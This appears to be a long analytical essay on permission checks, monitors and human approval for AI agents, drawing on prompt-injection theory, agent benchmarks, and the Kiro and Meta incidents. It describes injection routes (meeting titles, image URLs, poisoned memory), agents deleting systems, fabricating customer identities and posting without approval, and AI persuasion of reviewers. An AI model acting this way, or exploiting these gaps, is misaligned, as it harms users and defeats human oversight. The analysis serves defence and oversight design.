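It is harder to state what a complete defence would achieve. Noninterference, the property that AWS proved for its isolation engine, would require that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's private data. An assistant that answers meeting requests fails this test by doing its job, because its replies reveal when the user is free. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The two follow the same plan under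 the same monitor, but the reference agent's AI model never obeys text from outside. Say that an agent leaks a pair of secrets if some message from the attacker produces visibly different results for the two. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets s and t,

the agent leaks (s, t) implies the reference agent leaks (s, t).

The permission check allows an injected instruction to "send your calendar", since the attacker could have learned the same thing with a genuine meeting request, but it blocks "also include the reset code" because no genuine request would reveal the code.

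The definition is weaker than it looks, as Dongol acknowledges. Suppose the reference agent lets an outsider guess a four-digit PIN once and says whether the guess is right. The outsider can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so the reference agent leaks the difference between every pair. Another agent then counts as relatively secure even if an injection tricks it into sending the attacker the whole PIN, which a single guess would reveal only once in 10,000 tries.

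Dongol's main theorem, checked in Isabelle, concerns a "fence", in which the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call once the agent first reads outside text. Whatever that text contains, the agent is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of its messages but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the AI model's decision about when to obey does not depend on the secrets. The fence makes the agent much less useful, because an agent that loses its email tool on reading an email cannot reply. The definition of security does not account for this loss, since the reference agent loses the same tool, and a monitor that refused everything would also count as secure.

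### Seven assumptions about the deployment

Dongol lists seven conditions that a real installation must meet before the theorems apply, and ordinary products meet none of them.

*Trusted execution* means that a trusted program carries out the plan, so the AI model cannot skip or change a step. A typical coding assistant has no such plan, because its AI model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Without a plan, there is no reference agent to compare it with, and Dongol excludes such agents. This is a serious restriction. AWS built its gateway for agents that adapt as they go, and argues that a fixed workflow defeats the purpose of using a language model.

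*Complete mediation* means, as usual, that the monitor checks every request, and here also that it decides one request at a time. An assistant with its own unmonitored web browser violates this requirement. A framework that makes several tool calls at once to save time can violate it too. If €100 remains in a budget and the monitor checks two payments of €80 before recording either, both will pass.

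*Mediated reads* require that outside text reach the AI model only after the monitor has approved the read. Some email assistants might paste new messages into the prompt as they arrive, so the AI model would see any injected instruction while it still had all its tools.

*Silent denials* have no effect that the attacker can see. Visible refusals can leak information. For example, if a support agent may send messages only to existing customers and explains its refusals, a stranger can ask it to forward a note to Jane and learn from the refusal that Jane is not a customer. Dongol's framework can analyse visible refusals by modelling a stronger kind of attacker, but a defence may fail against that attacker.

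*Limited observation* means that the attacker cannot see the agent's internal steps or the monitor's records. This definition treats showing the user a reply as an internal step, but many chat windows can send data to outsiders when they display one. If the reply contains an image whose web address includes the user's account number, fetching the image sends the number to whoever runs that website, even though the agent has not called any tool.

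*Fresh sessions* must clear everything the AI model has kept from outside text, because a monitor may return the tools when a new session begins. An assistant with long-term memory does not meet this condition, because it might save an instruction from Monday's email and obey it on Tuesday, when it has its tools again.

*Trusted channels* are sources that the attacker cannot write to. Many calendars accept invitations from anybody, so a user's own calendar may not be one. An attacker can put an instruction in a meeting title, and the monitor will treat it as the user's own data and leave the tools available.

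Good engineering can meet some of these seven conditions. Dongol notes that a framework satisfies complete mediation and mediated reads if it checks every call and every fetch before carrying it out. Other conditions conflict with features that people want, such as memory. Even where all seven hold, the theorems cover only leaks. They do not cover an injection that makes the agent delete files without revealing anything, or a search engine run by the attacker, who would see the agent's queries and choose the answers.

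### Effects on safety and on the work

Much of the evidence about how these checks perform comes from τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, which simulate customer service at an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer. The agent has tools that change a database, and it receives a written policy on which changes are allowed. The agent completes a task if the database ends up in the right state.

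*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four small programs, called gates, on the airline tasks. Before the agent changes anything, a gate reads the database and checks one condition, such as whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model call to check each proposed action, giving the agent up to three attempts to pass. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on the same kind of task.

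| Study | Agent and domain | Measure | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini, airline | tasks completed | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| | gpt-4o-mini, airline | tasks completed in all five tries | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| | gpt-5.2, airline | tasks completed | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 26-billion-parameter Gemma, airline | changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
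| | the same, shop | changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, airline | tasks completed | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B, airline | tasks completed without a violation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | GLM-4-9B, airline | tasks completed | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| | GLM-4-9B, airline | tasks completed without a violation | 0.7% | 4.7% |

Refusing some of an agent's actions helps it finish its work. The airline's tools will carry out any well-formed request, so an agent that wrongly cancels a booking gets no error message and moves on. In 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures, the database was wrong and no tool had returned an error. A gate refuses the mistaken action and gives a reason, so the agent can try something else. The gain was concentrated in the 26 of 50 tasks where a gate refused something. Completion in those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

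Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which made 161 refusals, all correct. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were correct. Reddy and colleagues repeated the gpt-4o-mini experiment with 15 fresh runs per task and got almost the same improvement, but they did not repeat the gpt-5.2 experiment. They also wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, which probably makes the gates look more effective than they are. In the shop, where the tools already reject forbidden requests, similar gates made no improvement. The gates are also designed to let a call through if they crash, which keeps the agent working but weakens the guarantee.

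In the NOMOS results, the number of changes the agent made for the airline fell from 353 to 116, but almost all the lost changes were policy violations. The number that complied with the policy fell only from 119 to 113. The loss of useful work was greater in a separate test of prompt injection in workplace messaging. There, a stricter version of one rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

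Sah and colleagues found that their AI checker brought little benefit over 2,970 simulated conversations and roughly doubled or tripled the text the agent had to process. They report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions. This is hard to reconcile with their own audit, which found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's conversations at the shop. In one, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task in an account that nobody had shown to be the customer's.

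A checker that only reads text can't easily tell when a plausible name has been made up. A rule that takes the customer's identity from a signed token, as AWS's can, doesn't need to detect made-up names. The study is a weak basis for rejecting AI checkers in general, because both its AI models were small and each had to check its own work. On recorded runs of coding agents, Sistla and colleagues found that an AI checker using Claude Sonnet 5 caught 91.6% of attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of harmless runs.

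Tether did better on the same runs, stopping all 344 attacks and 4.7% of the harmless runs. However, its developers had refined the policy against runs from the benchmarks, and they counted only runs in which Tether could trace every action. They estimate that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious.

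The benefit of a check also depends on how often the agent would otherwise have gone wrong. In *Agenra*'s trials, fixed attacks made an unguarded Qwen model send the private report in 15 of 20 attempts, and the guard reduced this to none. When the researchers tested three configurations of newer Claude models on GitHub tasks, none of the 18 attacks on each succeeded, with or without the guard. Eighteen attacks are too few to show that such models do not need the guard. Dongol also cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences.

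## Harm done through permitted actions

A permission check can give the right answer to every request and still let an agent do serious damage. Computer scientists described this problem in ordinary software long before companies used AI agents. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs only to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps save a file. But on common operating systems it runs with all of the player's access, so it could search their email for secrets and sell them without breaking any of the system's rules.

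### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission, a direct right to use something such as a file, from authority, the ability to cause an effect either directly or through the behaviour of others. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to the computer's password file. A second program, Bob, does not, but it has permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob requests, Bob has authority to write to the password file. An administrator reading the list of permissions would find no entry that lets Bob write to the file.

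A shop's customers may have no permission to issue refunds, while its AI agent does and issues one whenever a complaint convinces it. Anyone who can tell a convincing story can therefore get a refund. The permission engine checks only whether the agent may call the refund tool.

Checking current permissions is easy but unsafe, as Miller explains, because it misses indirect access. Calculating exactly what authority Bob will eventually have, EA, is intractable, because the answer depends on what every program between Bob and the file will do. An analyst can instead calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it:

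EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

The largest set, TA, depends only on how permissions are arranged and allows for every program passing on whatever it can. BA is smaller because it also uses what the analyst knows about how some of the programs behave. If Bob's access to the file is not in BA, it is not in EA either, so Bob cannot get it by any route in Miller's model, which leaves out side channels. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these ideas using a small programming language.

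For an AI agent, TA is very large, because anyone who can get text to the model might gain authority over everything the agent has permission to do. A proof about the permission layer gives a smaller set, BA. If the layer never forwards a refund of $500 or more, no customer has authority to obtain one through the agent, but customers may still have authority over everything the rule permits.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

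In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change the system. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

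The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the newspaper's report, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It argued that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless someone changes that setting.

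The newspaper had reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December event conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. A role that was too broad would explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have given the same command, but this doesn't tell us how likely an engineer would have been to do so.

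Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. However, Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI had disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

Suppose that the Financial Times was right about the deletion and that AWS had a perfect proof that its permission engine was correct. Kiro requests the deletion of the environment, and its role allows this, so the proof guarantees that the engine will let the deletion go ahead. AWS had been using its verified authorization engine for nearly two years by then, and there is no sign in either account that the engine made a mistake. Other changes might have helped more than verifying the engine.

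| Change | Response to the deletion request | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect proof of the permission engine | allow | the same interruption |
| Advance check that no engineer's role can delete an environment customers are using | allow, unless someone has acted on the failed check | no interruption if someone has narrowed the role |
| Narrower role | refuse | no deletion, though Kiro may try something else |
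| Approval by a second person | wait | depends on whether the reviewer sees the danger |

The advance check would also use mathematical proof, but to verify the permissions in the role rather than the engine that applies them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS's Greenlight service does something similar with rules it derives from a customer's own guidelines. Greenlight also looks for gaps and conflicts in the rules, including combinations of access that could let an agent do something nobody intended, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026).

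A service like this might have found the excess permission in December 2025 if someone had given it the rule that engineers must not delete working environments. Millward reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told consulting firms that customers "need your help" setting up such tools.

A narrower role would have been a simpler fix. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems, whether or not they use AI.

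After the interruption, AWS began requiring peer review for access to live systems. This applies separation of privilege, a design rule that Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization* describes as requiring more than one condition or key before granting access. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counted as a "peer" or whether the requirement covered access by agents.

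### Forty refunds of $499

The Kiro case involved a permission that, according to Amazon, the engineer should not have had. But a shop can lose money even when its agent has only the permissions the shop meant to give it.

Suppose a shop's rule allows its agent to issue any refund under $500. A fraudster asks for a refund of $499 and gets it, then does this 39 more times. The permission engine checks 40 requests and answers all of them correctly, and the shop loses

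40 × $499 = $19,960.

The rule limits each refund but not their sum. The shop can fix this with a running total, which some permission systems can keep. If the total is capped at $1,000 a month, the engine will block the fraudster's third request, which would bring the total to $1,497.

The shop still has to decide what the total covers. If the count restarts with each conversation, the fraudster can start 40 conversations. If the shop counts by customer account, the fraudster can open 40 accounts and get one refund on each, for $19,960 again. The shop could instead limit total refunds to $5,000 a day. The fraudster could then take only $4,990 a day, but by taking it in the morning, they could force the agent to refuse honest customers' refunds for the rest of the day.

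Amazon has had a similar problem with its own AI spending. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.8 million on a job for Anthropic's Claude that went 860% over budget and failed. AWS has since previewed dollar limits on customers' spending on AI models, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. A limit can stop a failing job from costing more, but it will also stop a job that reaches the limit just before succeeding.

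No limit on amounts can tell the shop whether a customer's story is true. Suppose Ana and Ben each buy a lamp for $499 and write that it arrived broken. Ana's lamp did arrive broken, while Ben's is working on his desk. Their accounts have the same history, and the agent makes the same tool call for each of them. Write d(s, a) for the engine's decision, where s is everything relevant in the shop's records and a is the request. If

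s<sub>Ana</sub> = s<sub>Ben</sub> and a<sub>Ana</sub> = a<sub>Ben</sub>, then d(s<sub>Ana</sub>, a<sub>Ana</sub>) = d(s<sub>Ben</sub>, a<sub>Ben</sub>).

The engine has to pay both or refuse both, so it gets one wrong either way. A more complicated rule would not help, because it would use the same information. In Jackson's terms, the lamp's condition is not a phenomenon that the machine shares with the world.

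The shop can change this by collecting more information. For example, it might let the agent issue a refund only after the customer has returned the lamp and a warehouse worker has recorded that it is broken. This will catch Ben, unless he breaks the lamp before posting it. It also makes Ana wait, and it would not work for perishable goods such as a cake. The rule now depends on the worker's inspection, which the proof assumes is correct.

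How much this matters depends on how often people lie. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 such claims in a year and 50 are false. The agent or a member of staff might read each claim and catch 40 of the false ones, but also refuse 19 honest customers.

| Approach | Paid on false claims | Wrongly withheld from honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | $24,950 | $0 |
| Refuse every claim | $0 | $474,050 |
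| Judge each claim | $4,990 | $9,481 |

Judging the claims works far better than refusing them all and costs the shop much less than paying them all, but 19 honest people lose out. The permission engine behaves correctly in all three cases, so the shop can't use a proof about the engine to tell how accurate the judgements are.

### The case for least privilege

Amazon's explanation suggests a general defence of permission layers. In this view, harms like the Cost Explorer interruption are configuration errors in which somebody gave the agent more access than it needed. The fix would be least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's design rules, which gives each program only the access its job requires.

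Limiting a program's access to what its task requires often prevents such harm, and it can take very little effort. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways to copy a file on a Unix computer. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives a copying program the names of two files, which it must open itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the command shell opens the two files and passes only those to the program. The result is the same, but the program needs no access to other files. Similarly, a shop could give its agent only the order a customer is asking about instead of the whole customer database, so that the agent could not send the database to a fraudster.

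Least privilege particularly suits some jobs, such as those that mostly involve reading information, because an agent that could only read would be unable to delete an environment. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the Kiro team uses to investigate alarms. After an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent had a diagnosis ready in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on duty decided what to do. Only 3.1% of its tool calls do anything other than read information, so the team can put extra checks on those calls without slowing down most of the work.

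Somarouthu calls the reads "safe, reversible". That is reasonable if the worry is an outage, but once the agent has read a secret and passed it on, nobody can undo that.

A fixed role may be too broad at some moments and too narrow at others. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro want programs to receive authority "in the right amount and at the right time", which means that permissions should change as the work proceeds. For example, the shop's agent could receive permission to refund one order when the warehouse records its return, and lose that permission after paying the refund.

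But they also say that least authority, by definition, includes enough authority to do the job. If the job sometimes requires a dangerous action, least authority has to allow it. An agent that repairs broken environments may need to delete one and rebuild it, and the same permission will let it delete a healthy environment it has misdiagnosed as broken.

### The same action in different circumstances

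A role without the permission would have prevented any such harm, so calling the harm a configuration error is useful only if the excess permission could have been identified beforehand. One test is whether an administrator who knew the agent's job, but not what would happen that day, could have written a rule that allowed the useful actions and refused the harmful ones.

By Amazon's account, the Cost Explorer interruption was a configuration error in this sense. The engineer's permissions were "broader than expected", so someone had intended a narrower role. The forty refunds were also a configuration error, because an administrator could have set a limit on the total. Ben's false claim was not a configuration error, because the shop wanted to pay claims like Ana's and had no information that distinguished his from hers.

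Many jobs that companies might give to agents include actions like this.

| Action | Useful when | Harmful when | What might tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and rebuild an environment | it is damaged beyond repair | it works and customers are using it | a correct diagnosis |
| Refund a lamp | it arrived broken | the customer is lying | an inspection |
| Lock a bank account | a thief is using it | the owner is on holiday abroad | a call to the owner |
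| Restore last night's backup | an attacker has corrupted today's data | today's data is sound | a comparison with other records |

An administrator can turn some of these distinctions into rules. For example, a rule could let the agent delete an environment only if no customer has used it in the past hour. This would protect a healthy system with steady traffic, but it would block the repair of a badly damaged system that still serves a few customers. It would also let the agent delete a healthy system that is used only at the end of each month, because that system would look idle the rest of the time.

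A delay in reaching the owner of a bank account does harm whichever way the bank sets the rule. A thief has longer to empty the account if the agent must reach the owner before locking it, and the owner may be unable to pay for a hotel if the agent can lock it first.

Least privilege can still reduce the damage in these cases. The expected loss from an action over a year is roughly

n × p × c,

where n is how often the agent takes the action, p is the probability that the circumstances make it harmful, and c is the average cost when they do. Permissions can lower n by reserving the action for agents whose job requires it. They can also lower c. For example, a company could let its agent switch an environment off but not erase it until a week later, so that an engineer could restore it in minutes. The shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it. When the useful and harmful requests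 look the same, lowering p takes better information or better judgement.

Companies often get that judgement by having a person approve important actions. Wheatley reports that many users think this defeats the purpose of automation, because the agents are constantly waiting for people. Approval also helps only if the reviewer has information the agent lacks. A reviewer who sees only Ben's message and his order history has no better basis for a decision than the permission engine has.

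An agent can also gain authority beyond its permissions when a person acts on its advice. Suppose an agent like Somarouthu's can only read, and it wrongly reports that an environment is beyond repair. If the engineer on duty trusts the report and deletes the environment, the engineer is in the position of Miller's Alice, who has the permission, and the agent is in Bob's.

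## Effects that pass through people

AWS's case for checking tool calls starts from the claim that a language model "can't affect the external world directly". The model only produces text, and nothing happens until an orchestrator, the program that runs the agent, turns that text into a tool call.

This accurately describes the software. An AI model that writes "delete the database" deletes nothing unless a program carries out the command. But agents also show text to people, and an engineer who reads the same words can delete the database with their own password. The customers lose their data either way, but here the agent's permission layer can't block the deletion because the agent has made no tool call. AWS's word "directly" allows for this, since an effect that passes through a person is indirect.

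### Two incidents in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. In the only recent incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not say which incident this was, but said none of its recent incidents involved AI-written code.

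On this account, the tool did nothing that a permission check would normally stop. It read a wiki and answered an engineer, who then took the remaining steps.

Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting one team's error spread too far. The point about its systems is useful, because a limit on how much of the site one change can affect would have helped wherever the bad advice came from. But it is hard to accept that the cause was unrelated to AI when an AI tool supplied the advice. An engineer could have misread the same wiki, but someone who opens an old page may notice its date, and an answer inferred from the page may not include one.

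A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. The Information reported, from internal documents, that a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question, and that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent should have shown the answer only to the engineer. An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours other employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

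| Step | Who took it | Access used | Check that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting the answer | the agent, without approval | the agent's | hold every post until the engineer approves it |
| Acting on the answer | an employee | the employee's | require a second person for any change to who can see user data |

A permission layer around the agent could have enforced the first check, because software can recognise an attempt to post to a forum. This might not have prevented the exposure. The Verge notes that it is unclear whether the engineer had planned to post the answer anyway, and an engineer who believed the answer would probably have approved the post. The exposure came from the second step, which did not use any of the agent's permissions.

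Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, made much the same defence as Amazon. Clayton said that the agent had only given a bad answer, which a human could also have done, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on it had "known better, or did other checks". Clayton also said that nobody had mishandled user data. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues behind the exposure, so the agent's advice may not have been enough to cause it.

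Clayton is right that a colleague's bad advice could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show how often each kind of adviser is wrong, and The Verge points out that a person might have tested the answer before sharing it. Clayton also notes that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, since a footer identified it as one and the employee's own reply on the thread showed this knowledge. That is probably more worrying than Clayton intended, because labelling AI output is a common safeguard and here it made no difference. The agent "just needed a human to trust its output," Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro in *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

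People often follow personal advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to the AI model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the advice was about something consequential or hard to reverse, more than 60% said they followed it. Nearly all of the advice was harmless, so following it was usually reasonable, and the trial did not test how often people would reject bad advice.

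### Approval as an environment assumption

In Jackson's scheme, the argument for having a person approve an agent's actions is very short:

- E: the reviewer approves only harmless actions.
- S: the software carries out an action only if the reviewer has approved it.
- R: the software carries out only harmless actions.

R follows from E and S. Engineers can prove S, but nobody can prove E, so *Agenra* had to rely on its reviewers' judgement. Researchers can, however, measure how often that judgement is wrong.

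The largest published figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That would be appropriate if 97% of the requests were harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Once per session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

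The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was using the result to argue for replacing manual approval with an AI checker called auto mode, so it had an interest in people doing badly. But even if people are three times as careful with their own code, they will still approve most dangerous commands.

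Many users have stopped reviewing agents' actions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it has approved whatever the script contains.

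*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust it more. Refusing can be unsatisfying too. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

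### Better prompts

Reviewers do better when the prompt gives them more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

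Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
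| the same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last change, which only rearranged the information, may have made no difference, since the range of uncertainty around its effect includes zero. It also did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People let through 7 of 30 of these with each of the two fuller screens.

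The fuller screens roughly doubled the time per decision, which is fine for a few requests a day but less so for hundreds. These volunteers were probably more alert than reviewers at work, because half of the requests they saw were harmful. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and did much worse, though the two studies differ in other ways.

Even the best of these rates is poor by the standards of a proof. If a reviewer approves each harmful request with probability 0.242, independently of the others, the chance of refusing five in a row is

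(1 − 0.242)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.25.

There is a 75% chance that at least one of the five gets through. When P(not E) is that large, proving S hardly lowers the bound on the risk of failure.

Replacing the human reviewer with an AI checker lowers the error rate. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But this replaces an assumption about a person with one about a trained AI model, whose mistakes attackers can look for. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with examples built to fool it, 7% got through even after Anthropic had strengthened the checker.

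Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This may be reasonable, because people seem to pay more attention to some decisions than to others. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Presumably some of them spotted a danger and others just wanted the work done differently.

### Persuading the reviewer

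The reviewers discussed so far were only tired or badly informed. A reviewer can also be persuaded, because an agent that explains its request is also arguing for it, and AI models are good at arguing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and humans could persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated their agreement again. The best-prepared humans were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. To give them an advantage, the researchers let them help choose the topics, paid them to do about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

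The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, and still moved ratings 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accuracy mattered much less. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

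A reviewer has to act as well as form an opinion, and one does not predict the other. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested 14,779 people in the UK and found that talking with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. However, the AI models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

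There is also good evidence on the other side. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

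The hidden campaign failed largely because it had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged people to talk about economics, 40% of the targeted users never saw a mention of it. This is reassuring about chatbots and elections, but less so about approvals, because an approval prompt puts the subject in front of the reviewer every time. Persuasion also fades, from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months in Hackenburg and Wagner's follow-up, but a reviewer only has to stay persuaded long enough to click "approve".

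None of these experiments involved engineers judging commands, and an engineer with expertise and a job to lose may be harder to move than a paid volunteer. The experiments can't give us an error rate for approvals. They do make one kind of assumption very hard to defend. Moon and Varshney's proof holds for any output the AI model could produce, and this costs them little, because a check on a file path is immune to rhetoric. If the check is a person, E has to be something like

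for every text the agent could show, the reviewer refuses every harmful action.

A claim that an AI system cannot persuade people to cause harm is false if even one text succeeds. Moon and Varshney do not include persuasion among the properties that can be enforced at a system's boundary, and leave it to methods that work on the AI model itself.

### An assumption that changes when people rely on it

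Like people, lift brakes are unreliable, but engineers still put them in E because brakes wear slowly and the wear can be measured. A reviewer's attention can change within an afternoon, partly because of the software being verified.

An environment assumption has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running, but in 1997 Jackson considered a new system's effects on "human habits and skills" notoriously hard to predict. If the prediction is wrong, the assumption eventually turns out to be false. A company that tests its reviewers before it installs an agent therefore doesn't learn what it needs to know, which is how they will behave after they have approved a thousand harmless requests.

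This breaks the useful logical rule that making a specification stricter does no harm. Normally, if E and S entail R, and a stricter specification S′ implies S, then E and S′ also entail R. By that rule, requiring approval for more actions looks safe.

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Imagine an agent that makes 200 requests in a session. Under rule S, it needs approval for only the 20 riskiest, which include 90% of the dangerous ones. Under the stricter rule S′, it needs approval for all 200. If dangerous requests are spread evenly through the session, a quarter of them come in the first 50 prompts under S′, and the reviewer catches roughly

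- under S: 0.90 × 17% ≈ 15%
- under S′: (¼ × 17%) + (¾ × 5%) = 8%.

The stricter rule catches about half as many. The logic is still sound, but E differs between the two rules because the extra prompts changed the reviewer.

A better agent can have a similar effect. As it makes fewer dangerous requests, its reviewers have less reason to look closely. If they stop doing the work themselves, they may also lose the skill to judge it. A measured error rate is still worth having, but it applies to a particular agent, screen and workload, and someone has to measure it again when any of these changes.

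### What software can still enforce

A monitor can ensure that the right person has a chance to consider the right request before anything happens, but it cannot make that person think about it.

Rules about order are well suited to proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers write them in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example that an irreversible action on an object needs an earlier approval for that object. For deletions, this becomes

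for every object o and time t, if the agent deletes o at t, then someone approved deleting o at some t′ < t.

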